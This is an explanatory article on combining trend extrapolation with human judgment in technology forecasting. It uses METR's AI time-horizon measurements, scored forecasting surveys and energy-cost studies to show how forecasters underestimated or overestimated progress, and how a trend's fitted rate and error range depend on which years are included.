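# Combining statistical trend models with human judgment in technology forecasting

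## What trend models and human forecasters each contribute

Technology forecasters estimate how far a technology will have advanced by a given date, such as the price of a solar panel in 2030, or when it will pass a given mark, such as the year in which electric cars outsell petrol ones. They rely mainly on two kinds of forecast. A trend forecast uses a statistical rule to extend past measurements into the future, with a range of error. A judgmental forecast comes from a person who weighs whatever evidence she finds, without a fixed formula. The main reason to combine them is that they tend to go wrong in different ways.

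### A question and a measure

One question about AI progress that suits both trend models and human forecasters is what the best 80% time horizon reported by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, will be by the end of 2026. The best was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026. The question is based on one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) conducted from 20 April to 11 May.

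A time horizon is a length of task. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives an AI model six attempts at each task and fits a logistic curve, which relates the model's chance of success *p* to the human time *h*. With β for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

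ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β (ln *H*₅₀ − ln *h*)

where *H*₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, the human time at which the model succeeds half the time. Putting *p* = 0.8 makes the left side ln 4, so the 80% horizon is *H*₅₀ / 4^(1/β). It is always the shorter of the two.

An 80% horizon of 1.5 hours means that METR expects the model to succeed four times in five on tasks like those in its tests that take a skilled human an hour and a half. The hour and a half is a measure of the task's difficulty, and the model usually finishes several times faster than the human. The humans start each task without knowing the project, so their times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone familiar with it. A model's reliability also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. On tasks that take people between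 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Extending a line

METR (2026) published the horizons below in January 2026 for models from OpenAI (GPT-4, o3, GPT-5) and Anthropic (the Claude models). The last column shows how many times the horizon had doubled since GPT-4, calculated as the base-2 logarithm of each model's horizon divided by GPT-4's.

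| Model | Months after GPT-4 | 50% horizon (minutes) | Doublings since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23 | 60 | 4.1 |
| o3 | 25 | 121 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5 | 29 | 214 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 320 | 6.5 |

On ordinary graph paper the minutes would lie near the floor for two years and then shoot up. The doublings climb much more evenly, though they bend upward towards the end. A logarithmic scale plots the doublings: equal distances on it stand for equal multiples, so the step from 5 to 10 minutes is as tall as the step from 50 to 100. Suppose a quantity starts at *a* and grows by the same percentage every month. After *t* months it is *y* = *a* × 2^(*t*/*T*), where *T* is the doubling time, the number of months it takes to double. Taking logarithms gives

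log₂ *y* = log₂ *a* + *t*/*T*

which is a straight line with slope 1/*T*. Between the first row of the table and the last, 6.5 doublings in 32 months make a doubling time of about five months, or growth of about 15% a month.

A trend forecast continues such a line. METR fits its line through all the models that set a record, instead of joining two end points, and the result depends heavily on where the line begins. The doubling time is 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. Starting from the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, the next doubling to 640 minutes would fall in early June 2026, early April or late February respectively. One rule and one series give three dates, and somebody has to choose among them. (The table's values also predate a correction that METR made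 to its fitting method in March 2026.)

### Staying too close to the present

Status-quo anchoring means forecasting too little change because the estimate starts from the present value. The error is small when a series changes slowly, but when a series doubles every four months, a forecast of no change is too low by a factor of eight after a year. A forecast halfway between the present value and the trend is also too low. If the present value is one hour, the trend gives eight hours after a year, and the midpoint, 4.5 hours, is little more than half of that.

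The METR question shows how quickly a cautious forecast can become outdated. A forecast of perhaps two hours made on 20 April would have been wrong by 8 May, when METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. A single jump of this size is weak evidence of the trend's speed, because the record moves only when METR adds a model, but it does show why the starting value is a poor guide. Anchoring is also a matter of degree. The survey's groups all expected growth, with median forecasts between 3 and 4 hours, and whether they expected enough depends on the figure at the end of the year.

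Careful forecasters can make the same error through a good habit. They tend to start from a base rate, which is how often something happened in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. To judge whether a government will fall within a year, for example, they count how often comparable governments fell within a year. This protects them from being swayed by vivid stories about the case at hand, and since most governments survive most years, it usually keeps their forecasts appropriately close to the status quo.

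On a fast-growing series, the forecast depends on what the forecaster counts. Suppose that in November 2025 two forecasters use the five rows of the table to estimate the chance that the record of 320 minutes will rise by another 320 within five months. The first counts gains in minutes. From row to row these were 57, 61, 93 and 106, so a gain of 320 has never happened and she puts the chance near zero. The second counts doublings, finds one about every five months, and puts the chance at about a half. Both count correctly, but the first forecaster's reference class is faulty because it treats a minute gained at GPT-4's level as the same kind of event as a minute gained at Claude Opus 4.5's. A broader class would probably be worse, since few records of any sort double in under half a year.

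### Following the line too far

The opposite error is to extend a trend line past the point where the causes of the trend stop. Some causes of the rise in time horizons have limits. One cause is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, this training drove the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. One explanation for the faster growth since 2024 is that developers used to devote very little of their computing power to reinforcement learning and then raised the share quickly. That share cannot exceed 100%. If the explanation is right, part of the growth will end when the share levels off, even if the trend line looks straight until then.

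Fitting a curve that flattens doesn't reveal where growth will level off if the data cover only its early stage. Saturation, the slowing of growth as a series nears a ceiling, is usually modeled with an S-shaped logistic curve, *y* = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*))), where *L* is the ceiling, *m* is the midpoint and *k* is the growth rate. Well before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the curve is almost exactly the exponential *L*e^(−*km*) × e^(*kt*). Data from this stretch determine *k* and the product *L*e^(−*km*), but not *L* and *m* separately. A ceiling a hundred times higher, with a midpoint about 6.6 doubling times later, fits equally well. METR gives a similar reason for fitting an exponential, noting that when the data cover only the left side of the curve, small differences in them produce very different ceilings.

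METR adds that it has seen no sign of slowing. This is a fair description of the data and a good reason to prefer the exponential for the next few months. But it is weak evidence about the ceiling, because the early part of an S-curve would show no slowing either. Estimating the ceiling requires looking at the causes of the trend.

A trend line can also be wrongly extended to kinds of work it never covered. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations of METR's chart badly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. His evidence is usage data from inside OpenAI and Google, and he writes that OpenAI's own 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations imply. METR had already warned of a gap between its tasks and real work. Its tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, and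 its researchers found that AI agents did worse on messier ones. Newsroom America reports that models in METR's November tests also had to design new evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Naam's objection is strong against using the chart to forecast what offices or laboratories can automate, but much weaker against a forecast of METR's next reported number, which is all that the question about the end of 2026 asks for.

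### What each side has and lacks

A trend model's main strength is consistency. It always produces the same forecast from the same data, and it uses every data point, including those a person would forget. According to *Judgmental adjustments*, a section of an online forecasting textbook from OTexts, statistical models handle patterns in data much better than people, who tend to find patterns in noise. There is some evidence that the trend in METR's series is robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%.

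The choice of tasks affects the estimated trend. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Equal steps on the logarithmic scale may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Much of the growth from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell within this easy range. The faster growth since then did not, so Fithian's result does not explain it, but the result does cast doubt on any trend model that treats the early and late parts of the line as one steady process.

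What a trend model lacks is everything outside the series. The examples in OTexts are promotions, holidays, big sporting events and recent news that the data do not yet reflect. The METR question has its own equivalents, and a person could have found several of them on METR's website in April 2026:

- METR does not test every model, and a measurement takes at least one to two weeks, so a strong model released in December may not count in time.
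- It had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.
- It was working on harder evaluations, because the latest models could already do most of its tasks.

The last of these happened on 20 November, when METR published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Changing the tasks can shift the reported number even if AI has not changed, and a rule that uses only the old series cannot account for that shift.

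Human forecasters have this wider view, but their judgments are also inconsistent and biased. According to the OTexts textbook, practitioners adjust statistical forecasts much more often than they should, partly because this makes the forecasts feel like their own. Its example is Australia's Tourism Forecasting Committee, whose members came from the Treasury, airlines, banks and tourism bodies. The committee started from model-based forecasts and adjusted them by consensus in two rounds. Its long-run forecasts for domestic tourism were too optimistic, even after an analysis in 2008 had pointed this out. This is one committee, and the textbook leaves open whether its members had confused forecasts with targets. But knowing the industry did not prevent their over-optimism, and people with a stake in growth may be the least able to notice their own wishful thinking.

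### Five ways to combine them

- Adjust: a person sees the model's forecast and changes it, for instance because she knows that a laboratory is about to release a stronger model. This is judgmental adjustment.
- Average: the person and the model forecast separately, and a formula fixed in advance merges the two numbers, perhaps with equal weights. This is mechanical combination.
- Apply rules: an expert names the causal force on the series, meaning the direction in which known causes push it, and written rules turn that label into more or less trust in the trend.
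- Mix scenarios: forecasters draw up a probability distribution for each of several futures, such as continued growth and a slowdown, and weight them into a single mixture forecast.
- Show the model to the forecaster: she sees the trend forecast before she answers, and then gives whatever number she likes.

Whether forecasters adjust a model's forecast or are only shown its trend line, a person sees the line and makes the final decision. With adjustment, the model's number is the default and stands unless someone changes it, whereas a forecaster who has only seen the trend line can ignore it without giving a reason.

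## How forecasters and simple trend rules have done on technology questions

How much these methods can help depends on the errors forecasters make. Several organisations have compared technology forecasts with what later happened. They found that forecasters mostly expected too little progress on AI tests but too much from carbon capture and green hydrogen.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute then scored the forecasts on them. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to the actual AI result. MATH has competition mathematics problems,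 MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

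Events given a 9% probability should happen about one time in eleven, so a single miss at that probability is not necessarily a mistake. Four low probabilities look worse, but they count as fewer than four separate misses because the same improvement in language models probably led to all four results. Anyone who misjudged that improvement in 2022 was likely to miss all four.

The participants also estimated what would drive AI progress, and the superforecasters expected slow growth throughout. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares their estimates with those that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, used in its own forecasting model. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training runs to grow by 6.4 to 11% a year, while Epoch AI estimated 34 to 91%. After three years, the top of the superforecasters'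 range multiplies spending by 1.4 and the top of Epoch AI's range multiplies it by 7. The gap was similar for algorithmic progress, meaning better results from the same computing power. The superforecasters expected a gain of 1.2 to 1.6 times a year, and Epoch AI estimated 1.6 to 4.5 times. Both sets of figures are estimates, so the comparison doesn't show which was more accurate. The superforecasters' low estimates for spending and algorithmic progress are, however, consistent with their low forecasts for test scores.

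The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, too little to distinguish from chance.

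The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with two simple rules, a no-change rule that repeats the present value and a trend rule that continues the current rate of change. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule, even though the group was capable. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which is the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

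Part of the reason is that many questions were about rare events that did not happen. Suppose ten questions each concern a disaster with a true chance of 3%, and the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the result (1 if the disaster happens, 0 if it doesn't). On every question where nothing happens, a forecaster who answers 3% is penalized 0.0009, while a rule that always answers 0% gets no penalty. If the events are independent, there is about a 74% chance that none of the ten happens and the rule beats the forecaster, even though the forecaster knows the exact odds. The institute also cites questions about slow-moving quantities, whose trends persisted. Results on either kind of question are weak evidence about a series that doubles every few months.

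The median of all the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than an individual forecast, roughly the gap between a mid-ranked participant and one who just makes the top sixth. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

This result combines every subject, from bioweapons to renewable energy, so it does not establish that a trend rule beat people on AI. With 38 questions, the comparison could also miss a real but modest difference between the median and the trend rule. Scores on the AI tests rose far above their 2022 level, so the no-change rule must have done badly on them, and its good record came from other questions.

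### Forecasting AI one year ahead

Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people where AI would stand at the end of 2025. It found them mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so this group should have been less likely than most to underestimate AI.

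The table gives the results Epoch AI reported in an analysis written with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Its last column divides the median forecaster's expected rise by the actual rise, so a figure below 100% means the median forecaster underestimated the rise.

| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Expected rise / actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
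| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

The starting values include the scores of o3, a model that OpenAI announced while people were still answering. On FrontierMath, o3 raised the best score from 2% to 24%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, that was already above earlier respondents' median forecast for the end of 2025. Later respondents forecast much higher scores. The near-perfect 40% forecast therefore depends a good deal on people who had just seen the score jump, and it is poor evidence that they could have forecast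 the jump.

The other close results are less certain than they look. On RE-Bench, the final score comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better. On OSWorld, Epoch AI called the forecast fairly close when the recorded outcome was 66.3%, but a later correction to 72.6% widened the gap from about 6 points to about 13.

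Cybench was the clearest miss among the tests. Epoch AI identified two likely causes from the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts. Some did not extend the existing trend and only remarked that the test was hard. Others reasoned that companies would prefer not to publish a high score because it would suggest dangerous hacking ability. This second argument draws on outside knowledge that a trend model lacks, but it pushed the forecasts in the wrong direction.

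Forecasts were further off on revenue, partly because the survey showed an outdated baseline. The baseline was $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the December total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the displayed baseline, and the same multiple applied to $6.4 billion gives almost $22 billion. If respondents simply multiplied the figure they saw, the old baseline made their forecasts too low by a factor of about 1.4. They also expected too little growth, which contributed another factor of 1.4, because revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. Epoch AI puts more weight on growth, since many of the written explanations assumed revenue would only double or triple in a year, which gives at most $19.2 billion even from the correct baseline. Respondents might also have confused annualised revenue (the current rate scaled up to a year)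 with the year's total, but few of their explanations suggest it.

On SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, some respondents forecast too high a score, near 90%, because they reasoned that scores on such tests climb quickly through the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held the score down, citing estimates that 5 to 10% of them were flawed. OpenAI has since found more, reporting in February 2026 that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which would limit a model that solves every problem correctly to a score of around 84%. The forecasters who expected saturation may have been right about the S-curve but assumed too high a maximum score.

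### The expert panel

The spring 2026 survey that asked about METR's time horizon was one round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs every month. Most of the panel's questions are still open, but two sets of forecasts already look too low.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

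That miss is less serious than it sounds. According to a note beneath the institute's account, the test set held only 15 problems, so each one is worth nearly 7 points. When the panel answered, each of the four best models had solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, including two that none of those models had solved. Going from three solved problems to five is a smaller change in what AI can do than the move from 7% to 33% suggests, and a forecaster could hardly have fitted a trend to scores that move in such large steps. Still, the question was about the published score, and the median expert's forecast of it was far too low.

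On METR's 80% time horizon, the panel's median forecast for the end of 2026 was about 3.4 hours. Growth from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours 255 days later implies a doubling time of about 216 days. METR's January estimates were all faster. From the same starting point, and assuming that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon that METR used for those estimates, they give:

- 3.7 hours with the 196-day doubling time measured since 2019
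- 5.8 hours with the 131-day doubling time measured since 2023
- 10.9 hours with the 89-day doubling time measured since 2024

The panel's median was therefore close to the slowest of METR's trends and far below the recent ones. The 3 hours 6 minutes that METR reported on 8 May, while the Forecasting Research Institute's survey was still open, already covered about 84% of the rise that the panel expected by December. For the median of 3.4 hours to be exactly right, the record would have to rise by only another 18 minutes by then. That could happen if METR measured few new models or if its harder tasks lowered the scores, but the earlier trend suggests a larger gain.

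Working close to the measurements does not seem to keep a forecaster from being too conservative. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a forecaster who now works at METR reviews the predictions she published on 14 January 2026. Within weeks, the ones about software engineering felt "much too conservative" to her.

### An older record with no overall bias

An earlier set of AI forecasts shows no general tendency to underestimate. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, a website that pools many people's forecasts, and offered prize money for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of them had a clear answer. Open Philanthropy's analyst calculated the percentile at which each true value fell in the forecast distribution. A true value at the 90th percentile, for example, means that forecasters gave only a 10%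 chance to anything higher. If forecasts have no bias, the true values should spread evenly across the percentiles, and a statistical test over all the questions found no departure from this.

The forecasts were balanced overall because their errors cancelled out. AI benchmarks improved faster than forecast, while computing power and the number of published papers were lower than forecast. Economic indicators such as technology companies' market value were also slightly lower than forecast, though chance could explain that. Raising every forecast by the same amount would have made the benchmark forecasts more accurate and the rest less accurate.

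This record may have limited relevance to AI forecasting now. The analyst points out that one of the computing questions concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and that the six-month count of papers depends heavily on conference dates. Most of the questions came due before or soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Although the forecasts showed no bias, they were not very accurate. About 70% of them beat a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the whole range, but their average score was well below the Metaculus average for questions of this kind. When forecasters were too optimistic, the true value fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th. With well-calibrated forecasts, it would fall between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th. Their ranges were too narrow on the low side, and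 correcting the middle of a forecast does not fix that.

### Experts against models on energy costs

Energy technologies have long cost records, which allow a direct comparison of experts and trend models. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts made at various past dates with the costs observed in 2019, using six energy technologies that had both kinds of data. The expert forecasts came from elicitation, in which researchers question specialists in a structured way and record a range as well as a best estimate. The study compared this one expert method with four model-based ones, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, one of the participating institutes.

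The models came in two families. As Meng and colleagues describe them, one family follows Wright's law, which ties cost to how much of the technology people have installed:

cost = *a* × *x*^(−*b*)

Here *x* is the cumulative amount installed, *a* is a constant and *b* sets how fast costs fall. Each doubling of *x* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so with *b* = 0.32 every doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. The other family uses the general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of how much anyone installs. Forecasting cost with Wright's law also requires a forecast of installations, so human judgment can enter there even when the cost rule is fixed.

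The 2019 costs fell within the models' ranges more often than within the experts', and the models' median forecasts were closer. When Meng and colleagues forecast costs for 2030, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the models'. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, note that reviews of past expert forecasts often find serious overconfidence, with ranges so narrow that too many outcomes fall outside them.

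However, both experts and models underestimated progress in almost every technology. For wind power, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that costs fell far more in the five years after a 2015 survey than its experts had predicted. Experts in 2020 expected costs in 2050 to be half what the 2015 group had forecast, largely because costs had already fallen.

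By contrast, forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected too much progress in hydrogen and carbon capture. The choice of technologies may explain the difference. Comparisons like that of Meng and colleagues include only technologies that have a cost record and an expert survey, which may favour those that had already begun to succeed. Direct air capture was barely operating in 2022, and its forecasters had to rely more on plans than on data. There is too little evidence to settle this, but the tournament results are a reason not to assume that experts are always too pessimistic.

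### What a trend line would have corrected

A trend line helps most when past data exist and forecasters do not use them. Cybench is the best example, because some respondents said in effect that they had considered the test's difficulty and ignored its past scores. METR's time horizon is probably another, although the size of the correction depends on which period the line covers. Plotting each value at its own date would also have shown that the revenue figure was old. People leave growth out partly for psychological reasons, even when they can see it on a graph.

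Simple rules can restrain optimism too. The AI Digest also asked what share of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The share had been about 0.4%, the median forecast was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%, so repeating the old value would have been much closer. For direct air capture, the amount captured started at no more than 0.01 million tonnes, unless it had shrunk since 2022, so the superforecasters' median required it to grow at least 5.7-fold a year for two years. A trend model would have forecast that only if the data already showed a very steep rise.

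Some errors were on questions with no data series to extend. The Olympiad result was a single event with a yes or no answer. The AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its internal rating of the risk that its models help people build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The median respondent gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. According to Epoch AI, many respondents doubted that models could devise truly new threats and did not expect them to give novices much practical help, which was the other way to meet OpenAI's definition. Correcting that mistake required reading the definition closely and knowing something about biology.

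Extrapolation would not have prevented other errors, because the trend changed. FrontierMath jumped from 2% to 24% in one announcement, and revenue grew faster than the two or three times a year that respondents were already extrapolating. The models also fell short on energy costs, which Meng and colleagues attribute to structural change across the sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. A specialist might have foreseen these causes, which a cost curve could not include, yet the specialists' forecasts were further from the 2019 costs than the models' were.

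## Fitting a trend forecast and its range of error

Building a trend forecast takes five steps: choosing a measure, choosing a scale, choosing which years to include, fitting a line, and putting a range of error around it. Software can fit the line, but the other four steps need judgment. On METR's series, the choice of years affects the forecast most.

### The measure and its scale

A price or a time horizon can keep doubling or halving for a long time, but a test score or success rate can't exceed 100%. A rising straight line fitted to such a score eventually passes that limit. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that the company's AI agents complete on their own rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Adding another 23 points every seven months gives 69% in May 2027, 92% in December 2027 and an impossible 115% in July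 2028.

The usual remedy is to extend the trend in the log odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which METR also uses when it fits success rates. The log odds rose by 1.05, from −1.21 to −0.16. Repeating that rise every seven months gives 71%, 87% and 95% for the same three dates. The two methods differ by only two percentage points in May 2027, so the choice of scale hardly matters for a short forecast. Two readings are too few to establish a trend. The log odds method also assumes a ceiling of 100%, which is too high if some tasks are faulty, as they were on SWE-bench Verified.

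A logarithmic scale suits an unbounded quantity that grows by a steady percentage. METR tested whether horizons grow this way, using models released between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also found very similar trends in the 50% and 80% horizons, which supports using a growth rate from the 50% series to forecast the 80% horizon.

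### Fitting the line

Log-linear regression draws the straight line that lies closest to the logarithms of the data. Let *z* be log₂ of the horizon and *t* the release date in months. The line is *z* = *a* + *bt*, and least squares gives the slope

*b* = Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)(*zᵢ* − *z̄*) / Σ(*tᵢ* − *t̄*)²

where *t̄* and *z̄* are averages. The doubling time is 1/*b*. For the five models from METR's January table, *b* is 0.203 doublings a month, so the horizon doubles every 4.9 months. Twelve months after Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2026, the line reaches about 27 hours.

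Models released far from the average date have the most influence on the slope. GPT-4 came out almost two years before the other four and accounts for 74% of the sum in the denominator. Without GPT-4, the doubling time falls to 3.9 months and the forecast for November 2026 rises to 48 hours.

The random walk with drift treats the data differently. Farmer and Lafond use it in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), where *y* is the logarithm of a technology's cost:

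*yₜ* = *yₜ₋₁* + *μ* + *nₜ*

In a random walk with drift, the logarithm changes each year by a constant drift *μ* plus a random shock *nₜ*. The estimate of the drift is the average yearly change, and the forecast adds that drift to the latest value. A regression forecast extends the fitted line, so a surprising last reading changes it little, whereas a random walk carries the whole surprise forward. On METR's five models, the two methods give nearly the same forecast because the last reading, Claude Opus 4.5, lies close to the line. The random walk gives 29 hours for November 2026.

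### How the range widens

A random-walk forecast *τ* steps ahead can miss for two reasons. New shocks accumulate along the way, and the estimated drift is slightly wrong. If *K* is the standard deviation of one shock, *τ* independent shocks have a variance of *τK*². A drift estimated from *m* past changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and the forecast multiplies that error by *τ*. Together they give

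variance of the error = *K*² (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

In short forecasts, most of the uncertainty comes from accumulated shocks, and the range widens with the square root of the distance. When the forecast covers a longer period than the record (*τ* > *m*), uncertainty about the growth rate contributes more, and the range widens almost in proportion to distance. Farmer and Lafond also account for having to estimate *K* from the same data. This multiplies the expected squared error, in units of the estimated *K*², by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), which doubles it when there are five past changes.

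The AI models in METR's data were released at uneven intervals, but the method still works if the drift and the variance of the noise both grow with the length of each gap. The five models then give a *K* of about 0.26 doublings for one month. Twelve months ahead, the standard deviation of the error is about 1.04 doublings, or a factor of two, so the range around the 29-hour forecast runs from 14 to 60 hours. Because the estimates come from only four gaps, such a range should contain the outcome about 60% of the time.

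Even that range is unreliable, because 92% of the estimated noise comes from a single jump, when the horizon doubled in the two months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3. If METR had not tested o3, the same calculation would have produced a far narrower range.

For technology costs, there is better evidence that the formula works. Farmer and Lafond tested it on 53 technologies by hindcasting, which means making a forecast from the data up to a past year and comparing it with what followed. Because some technologies have much more erratic costs than others, they divided each error by that technology's volatility before pooling the errors. The pooled errors grew with the forecast horizon roughly as the theory predicts, after an allowance for the relation between shocks in neighbouring years, which makes real errors larger than the simple formula gives. They kept only technologies whose costs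 had clearly improved, so the test is less informative about technologies that stall from the start.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy and colleagues (2013) hindcast the costs of 62 technologies with six competing rules. Wright's law did best, and the generalised Moore's law came close behind because cumulative production, on which Wright's law depends, tends to grow exponentially. If cumulative production is *x* = e^(*gt*), Wright's cost *ax*^(−*b*) becomes *a*e^(−*bgt*), which falls by a constant percentage each year, as in the generalised Moore's law. A forecaster who has no forecast of production therefore loses little accuracy by extrapolating the cost trend over time.

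### Choosing the window

The error formula assumes that the drift never changes, which is the main doubt about using it on METR's series. METR's doubling time is 197 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These imply that the horizon would grow from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 to about 19, 37 or 93 hours a year later.

A long window averages out more noise, but a short one adapts faster if growth has sped up. With the noise estimated above, using 12 months of data instead of 32 raises the drift's contribution to the error a year ahead from about 0.5 doublings to 0.9. The 89-day and 197-day forecasts differ by 2.3 doublings at that horizon. If growth did speed up, using the old rate adds much more error than the extra noise of a short window. If it didn't, the faster rate fitted to the short window reflects a run of good models rather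 than a new trend.

Even with a fixed window, the range of forecasts is wide. METR gives a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, which implies forecasts for November 2026 from 57 hours down to 26. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. METR's new suite shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. It also sped up the trend since 2023 by lowering the early estimates, for two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57% and raising the later ones, for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

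Forecasters have faced this choice before. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the series' doubling time at 135 days for that year, about 185 days for 2024 and about 210 days historically. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that in January 2026 the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and that she raised this to a median of 24 because growth might have sped up. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours, a factor of about 1.6 either side of the median, compared with about 2 for the random walk above. Her median was still much closer to the forecast from the slowest window than to the one from the fastest. Cotra, who is now at METR, soon felt that her predictions were too conservative.

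Later readings allow a rough test. The table starts from 320 minutes and projects growth at each doubling time to the date of a later model. For Claude Mythos Preview, it uses 8 May, the date METR published the reading, so the projections run slightly too long.

| Model | 197 days | 131 days | 89 days | Reported 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2.5 months later) | 7.0 hours | 8.0 hours | 9.7 hours | about 12 hours |
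| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (by 8 May 2026) | 9.5 hours | 12.8 hours | 19.4 hours | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (early September 2026) | 14.5 hours | 24 hours | 49 hours | about a work week |

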